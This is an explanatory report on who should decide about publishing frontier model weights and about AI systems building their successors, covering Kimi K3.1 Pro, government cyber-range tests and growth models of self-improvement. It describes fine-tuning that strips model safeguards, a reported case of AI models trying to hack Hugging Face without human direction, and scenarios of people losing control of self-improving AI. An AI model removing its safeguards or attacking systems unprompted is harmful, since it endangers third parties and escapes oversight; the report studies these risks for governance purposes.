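# Who should decide on open release of powerful AI models and on AI self-improvement: companies, the public or international rules

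## The two decisions and who makes them now

Two decisions about advanced artificial intelligence now rest mostly with the companies that build it. One is whether to publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The other is how far to let AI systems design and train their successors. Both can affect people outside the company, and governments, researchers and some of the developers have begun to ask who should make these decisions.

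### Weights, and what publishing them means

A large language model such as Claude, GPT or Kimi is essentially a collection of billions or trillions of numbers, which *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) likens to dials. During training, the model takes in vast amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model can predict text well enough to write it. The final values, called weights or parameters, hold much of what the model has learned. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), but they are easy to copy because they are stored as files.

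Developers and users can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, usually on a modest amount of new data, to change how it behaves. A hospital might do this to make a model better with clinical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, points out that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. Larger-scale training can make a finished model more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training, and lists gains in coding, 3D design and financial research.

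Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, posted the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and so needs powerful hardware, but anyone with that hardware can run it without going through Moonshot.

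A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced one such model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can change this arrangement at any time. Moonshot cannot do the same for copies of Kimi on other people's machines. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once a model's files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

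An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it. People often call open-weight models "open source" too, even though their developers may not disclose the training data or development history. The OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can publish or withhold code, documentation, data and weights separately. The weights matter most for who controls a model, because others need them to run and repurpose it.

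Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) in 2025, according to the OECD. The dispute is about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some model families but keep their most capable systems closed, whereas Moonshot publishes the weights of its flagship. The capability gap between open and closed models can be small. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its index at its October launch, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading closed model. Newer closed models have come out since.

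### From writing code to training a successor

Automated AI research means AI systems doing part or all of the work of developing AI. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The loop is "full" when it no longer needs people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for this full version, in which a system can design and develop its own successor autonomously. Everything companies do today falls short of that, and how far short is easiest to describe by what people still have to do.

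At the low end, AI writes code. In the first years of chatbots, engineers copied short snippets from a chat window into their editors. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. People still say what the code is for and review it, and at Anthropic that review has become a bottleneck.

At a more advanced stage, AI runs experiments. A person sets the goal and the measure of success, and the system works out how to get there. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Within a year, Anthropic's models overtook skilled human researchers on this narrow task.

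Choosing what to research is harder to hand over to AI, and it is harder to tell when a company has done so. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic thinks humans keep an advantage, for now, in what researchers call taste: picking problems worth the effort, telling sound findings from doubtful ones and sensing when to abandon a line of work.

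In the most extreme form of AI self-improvement, AI trains its successor without people. In mid-2026, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it might come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Compute would then largely determine the pace of progress, and people would move into checking and oversight.

AI can speed up a company's research without fully automating it. If AI does most of the work and people only direct it, each person can direct far more work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mainly because of AI assistance. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) draws on this estimate to ask what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, which any rule on the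 subject would have to define. The answer is not obvious, because the same tool can fix a bug and propose a training method.

### How companies decide today

Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro is fairly well documented. The company noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It removed security-related data from the training, which lowered the model's score on an in-house hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. It also stated that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

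This reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge already allow. Moonshot could also point to a rival's open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's own count scored 85.7 percent on the same test, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). However, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, credits the company with arguing its case openly but observes that the key comparison rests on an internal benchmark that outsiders cannot check. The OECD also warns that if every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, tolerance for harm can rise a little each time without anyone deciding to raise it.

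Commercial motives also affect the choice. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights let Moonshot draw on hardware that other firms had already paid for. That is a sound business reason to publish them, but it has no bearing on whether the release is safe.

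Between K3's launch and the publication of its weights, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Moonshot published the weights by the date it had already announced. A finding of stronger hacking skills would have been a better test of how much say the two government institutes had in the release.

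Other developers set different limits on release or do not state any publicly. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025 and found no commonly accepted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Meta had just published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Some legislatures have acted since, but the company still normally decides whether to publish.

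The decision to use a model to help develop its successor gets less attention, partly because there is no launch. Staff begin working with the new model, sometimes well before customers can. Anthropic's charts of its own productivity list the model Mythos Preview twice, once when employees got access and again when it was released.

The formal limits that exist come mainly from the companies' own safety policies. These often rely on a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra duties or a halt apply. Anthropic's policy has a related threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, automation of that research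 must be a plausible cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded that the company had probably crossed it already, based on the policy's wording and the public version of the report on METR's study of Anthropic. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

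Her reading relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about as far as outside scrutiny of this decision has gone. Over 11 weeks, METR's team saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So Anthropic wrote the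 threshold, judged whether it had met it, and controlled how much of the evidence the public could see. Its stated reason for secrecy is reasonable, which is partly why the arrangement is hard to fix.

### Why the two decisions come up together

Both decisions affect people who had no part in making them. Someone could use a downloaded model to attack a firm that never agreed to the model's release. Automated research may bring patients new medicines sooner if it goes well, but Anthropic describes a scenario in which small flaws in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

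The two decisions are also technically linked, because published weights give others a starting point for further training. A decision about release is therefore partly a decision about who can attempt self-improvement. Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3 included the weights, a technical report and key parts of the infrastructure behind its training, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) also covers training code. People do build on such releases. By March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined, though most of those variants are presumably modest adaptations. Improving a frontier model further would still take a great deal of compute, so publication lets more people attempt it, but not everyone.

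The two decisions differ in ways that matter for any rule governing them. A company publishes weights in a single public act, on a known date, and the release can't be undone. Automating research happens gradually and out of public view, and the company can reverse it as long as it controls the systems involved. A company can also reject one and pursue the other extensively. Anthropic keeps its weights closed but gives Claude a growing share of its research, so a ban on open release would not affect that research.

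### Who decides, at what level, and by what default

Proposals for changing this disagree first about who should decide. Companies know their own models best but also have the most to gain from permissive decisions. A state can compel disclosure and punish violations if it has people who understand what they are examining. Citizens could take part more directly through public deliberation, in which they learn about a question, discuss it and give a considered judgement. Anthropic has said that people outside AI companies should take part in deliberations about self-improvement and has offered to organise conversations, but being consulted by a company does not give people a vote on what it does.

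Open release is hard for any one country to govern alone. A company in Beijing made Kimi, a platform based in New York distributes it, and people anywhere can run it. With self-improvement, the problem is competition. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and argues that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in front. A joint pause would therefore depend on verification, which means checking that a company or state is keeping an agreement. This is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

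At present, companies may generally publish weights and automate research unless a specific rule forbids it. Licensing would reverse this default by forbidding an activity until a public authority permits it. Many schemes combine the two, leaving developers free below a capability threshold and requiring permission above it. The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is; METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If an activity is allowed until forbidden, it continues while people argue, and once a company has published weights, a later ban cannot retrieve the files. Licensing suits open release fairly well because publication is a single identifiable act. It suits automated research less well because a regulator would have to decide at which point in months of ordinary work with an AI system the company should have stopped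 to ask for permission.

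## What changes when a powerful model's weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses some control over the model with the first download, and gradually loses more as people modify it and run it in private.

### From upload to private use

Before publication, the model runs only on servers the developer controls. The developer can log requests, block dangerous ones, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Many open-weight models go through this stage briefly. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. As Maier observed, until then "open-weight" described an intention, and Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

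The developer uploads the files to a site such as Hugging Face, and other people copy them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that a developer can work with the hosting site to stop further downloads but can't revoke existing copies, which people can pass on directly to one another. Limiting downloads to approved people may not help. Meta tried that with its first LLaMA model in 2023, but people without approval got copies anyway.

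Once the weights are published, the developer also loses the ability to patch the copies other people hold. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and the flawed one stays in circulation.

People then fine-tune their copies. The filters and monitoring around a closed model are part of the developer's service, so they aren't included in the published weights. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo it. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to fine-tune one themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

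Monitoring lasts longest, because it depends on where people run the model. The developer cannot see use on a private computer or, by default, on rented general-purpose servers. But companies that specialise in hosting particular models know which model a customer is using, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to watch for misuse. That may matter for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run at home. A well-funded attacker could still avoid these hosts by renting hardware.

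Licences and usage policies still formally apply after a model's weights are published. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 21.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a policy on acceptable use. They add that even where a court might enforce such a policy, the developer often has no practical way to detect a breach. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models.

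### Measuring what a release adds

Irreversibility matters much less if a model gives attackers nothing they lacked. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, using a six-step method adapted from computer security. The table gives their assessment of cyberattacks that use a model to search software for flaws automatically.

| Step | What the analyst sets out | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
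| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states hunt for software flaws |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Layered security, defenders' own scanning and rewards for reporting flaws |
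| Marginal risk | What evidence shows that open models add to the threat | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders can adapt | Fairly well, since they can use AI too and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What the conclusion assumes | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and more capable models do not upset the balance |

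On this evidence, they judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about altered sexual images of people who had not consented, where open models had already done clear harm and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. Researchers had disagreed partly because each had covered different steps.

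The last row of the table is now the most out of date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. It is no longer safe to assume that better models will leave the balance between attack and defence roughly where it was.

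The fourth row depends heavily on the choice of comparison. An open model can add real risk even if its test score is the same as an existing closed model's. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models in July, they switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, but anyone who downloads the open model can use its full ability. The size of the added risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well. Users do find ways around them, and a company may struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same thing.

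The framework is not enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and covers only threats that someone has already identified.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI has since put the gap in general performance at 4 to 8 months, using outside data.

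In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

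The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

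AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Newer open models have gone further. Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in software that Chrome relies on, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

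Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap, even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking skills before release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers tests on three new ranges with stronger security. On one of them, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that they are close. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

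Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Closed models have also advanced. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had just beaten the hardest range AISI had built. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a different index and a different leading open model, GLM-5.3.

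A steady gap lets defenders estimate how long they have, but the harm an attacker can do depends on how capable the model is, and that keeps rising. The ranges are also easier than many real targets. "The Last Ones", for example, has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that an open model can now attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access.

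### Testing for the worst before release

Developers can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so they need to know beforehand what other people could turn it into. They had usually tested whether the model refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what a copy could do with its safeguards removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to create the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could.

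The team, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

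In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model. The extra training did little to improve its hacking. The model stayed below o3 throughout, and on OpenAI's own cyber ranges every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group then concluded that even the altered model had not reached "High" in either field.

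This was a more thorough test than most open models get, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses. Their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. On the other hand, they did not give rival open models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Like the OECD, they warned that small increases in risk can build up over many releases, so they want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

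OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result against its own threshold. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The reassuring result also applies only to the model tested. Open models now complete attacks on AISI's ranges, and Wallace and colleagues themselves expected even small open models might eventually reach "High".

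If others can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, presents evidence that filtering the text a model first learns from can build in safeguards that resist tampering. This is plausible because uncovering knowledge a model already has should be easier than teaching it a subject from scratch. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, cutting some biology data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model that had kept all that data and found no substantial difference in biology. This doesn't refute the case for thorough filtering, since halving the data is very different from removing it, but it does suggest that partial filtering achieves little.

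Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Knowledge of particular pathogens is found in a limited set of documents, whereas hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing material later.

### What open weights make possible

Independent research is the benefit that most clearly requires the weights themselves. Scientists who study how a model works internally have to examine its numbers, which an ordinary chat service doesn't show. AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. Publication also lets other scientists repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with closed models, which companies often retire. Safeguards can also interfere with research, since simulating how people behave online,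 including how they insult one another, requires a model that doesn't tone everything down. Even with the weights, researchers can't trace where a model's biases came from without the training data, which developers often keep to themselves.

Defenders benefit as well. The Decoder reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face without human direction, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. This one case doesn't prove that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

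Open weights increase competition because a small company can build a product on an advanced model without paying to train one. Customers can also change hosts or adapt the model themselves, which makes it harder for one supplier to raise prices or impose new terms. Kapoor and colleagues add that products built on the same few models share the same weaknesses, and that easily modified models could reduce that danger. They doubt that open weights do much to reduce market concentration in chips and computing power.

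The privacy benefit of open weights matters most to organisations that can't send their data elsewhere. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines, so confidential records never reach the developer. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the reasons open models remain important. The benefit is smaller if the organisation has to rent servers to run a very large model.

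The savings can be large. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for the older Opus 4.5. These were hacking tasks at list prices, so the gap may differ for other work, and low prices help attackers as much as anyone else. Estimates of the wider economic value are less certain, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that they have to infer it mostly from studies of open-source software and open science.

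Governments also have reason to want open models because they reduce dependence on foreign companies. A country that relies on a foreign company's closed service could lose access through a business decision or a political dispute, but nobody can take back weights it has already downloaded. France sees the open models of Mistral, its leading AI company, partly as a route to this independence. Open weights also let people adapt a model to their own language and decide what it may discuss, whereas the developer of a closed model decides that for all its users. But a country that can't train its own models still depends on others for new ones.

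Many of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital summarising clinical notes has little use for a model that can break into a corporate network. Limiting the most dangerous models could therefore preserve much of this value, although competition and national independence would benefit less if open models fell far behind.

### The letter of July 2026 and the replies

The release of Kimi K3 made these arguments an urgent political dispute in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, dozens of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on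 open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. He credits Microsoft with organising the letter, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led it.

The signatories include Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined a little later, even though both sell access to closed models. Many of the companies sell the chips or rent out the servers that other people use to run open models. This financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes the number of signatories weak evidence that open release is safe.

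They concede that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outside researchers will find problems a single company would miss. They add that closed models aren't automatically safe, because they can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

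Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a "public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

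Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as his main example. An attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus with a capable model, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but warned that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

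Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall a published model but calls prohibition a mistake. He argues that if American developers withdrew, Chinese models would spread anyway and the United States would lose its chance to make open models safer. He wants the government to promise payments totaling tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. His plan depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove, and those are still at an early stage.

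The letter argues against a ban that its most prominent critic, Amodei, doesn't want. They disagree about whether to test models before release or wait for demonstrated harm before restricting them. Waiting is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so by the time harm appeared it would be too late to act. Testing before release avoids that problem if somebody can stop a release when the results are bad. Amodei did not specify who, and giving a public authority that power would be a form of licensing.

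### Between open and closed

A developer has options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. In a staged release, it widens access step by step and checks for problems before each step. In a restricted release, it limits who gets the model or sets conditions on its use.

The simplest kind of staging is to offer the model as a service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with both Kimi models. Outsiders can then test the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. For Kimi K3 this interval lasted 11 days, which was enough for a quick check but too short for a thorough one. The British and American institutes managed only a selective set of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and published preliminary results four days before the release deadline.

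A developer can also decide when to publish a model's weights based on the gap between open and closed models. Moonshot did roughly this when it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models at least three months old. This gives defenders some time to prepare, but open models may later become as dangerous as closed ones.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a more formal scheme with several tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models would stay fully open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified identities and credentials. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without holding the weights. Some future models might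 be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and Özcan and colleagues accept that much of the world might then never have access to them.

The tiers preserve some benefits of open release better than others. A sandbox suits many scientific experiments, but it doesn't let a bank keep its data in-house or let a country stop depending on its supplier. Vetted researchers who download the weights have more freedom, but the risk is greater because a single leak would have the same result as full publication. The sandbox is safer because its operator can still close an account or shut down the sandbox entirely.

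Somebody also has to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, because formal international standards take too long. But specialists may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create such a weapon without human experts, but they studied different kinds of systems and differed widely on how urgent the danger was. Anyone setting a threshold for publication would have to choose between such judgements before the release, because wrongly allowing it could not be corrected afterwards.

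## What changes when AI systems build their successors

When a company uses AI to develop AI, each improvement can speed up the next. How far this feedback loop goes depends on how quickly the research gets harder and on which parts of the work AI can't speed up.

### The loop and its brakes

AI models improve when companies train them with more computing power and when researchers find better methods. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of the two. Anthropic has sometimes called better methods "compute multipliers", because a method that is twice as efficient has the same effect as twice the computing power. AI systems can work on methods directly but can't quickly add chips or power stations, so the self-improvement loop mainly involves software.

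Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers often have to train a small model to test a new idea. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas have to wait. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its employees' work with Claude had already produced far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Experiments also take time. A company can run many small ones in parallel, but it must wait for a large training run to end before studying the finished model. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months.

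Researchers also have to judge what to try next, and Anthropic tested how well models do this. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent.

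Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slow parts of a job limit how much faster the whole can get. If programming takes up 30 percent of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 70 percent remains, so the project is only about 1.4 times as fast. But the slow parts can change. When human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company had Claude review proposed changes as well. Anthropic estimates that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

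### A simple growth model

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down can depend on a single number, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability here means how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the capability. The lower r is, the more quickly good ideas become harder to find.

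Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort per month grows in proportion to software capability. Each doubling of capability then doubles the pace of research. But the next doubling also takes more work, because cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time. Dividing the extra work by the extra pace gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

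For r = 1.5 this is about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer, even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
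| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | about 20 | 30 | about 59 |

With r at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 29 months. That is impossible, so the model can't predict where the process ends. It does show that a modest difference in r determines whether the loop accelerates or fades.

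The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it can reverse the result. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Doubling the labour while the number of chips stays the same then makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. For r = 1.5 that is about 1.12, so the loop slows down. It would speed up only if r exceeded 2. More efficient software would offset some of this slowdown by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and companies can buy more chips.

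Estimating r requires a record of how much the software improved and how much research went into it. Both are hard to measure, since ideas arrive unevenly and one researcher may get far more done in an hour than another. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress when it worked inside Anthropic, but it could not publicly describe them or the details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't use those estimates to work out whether r at Anthropic is above or below 1.

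METR could publish only qualitative findings. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence against a very low r. But r can fall later as researchers use up the easier ideas, and a year of fast progress would use them up sooner.

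### Code and productivity at Anthropic

The figures in Anthropic's June 2026 account come from the company's own records. Anthropic based its claim that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May on a count of the lines it could attribute to Claude. It also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

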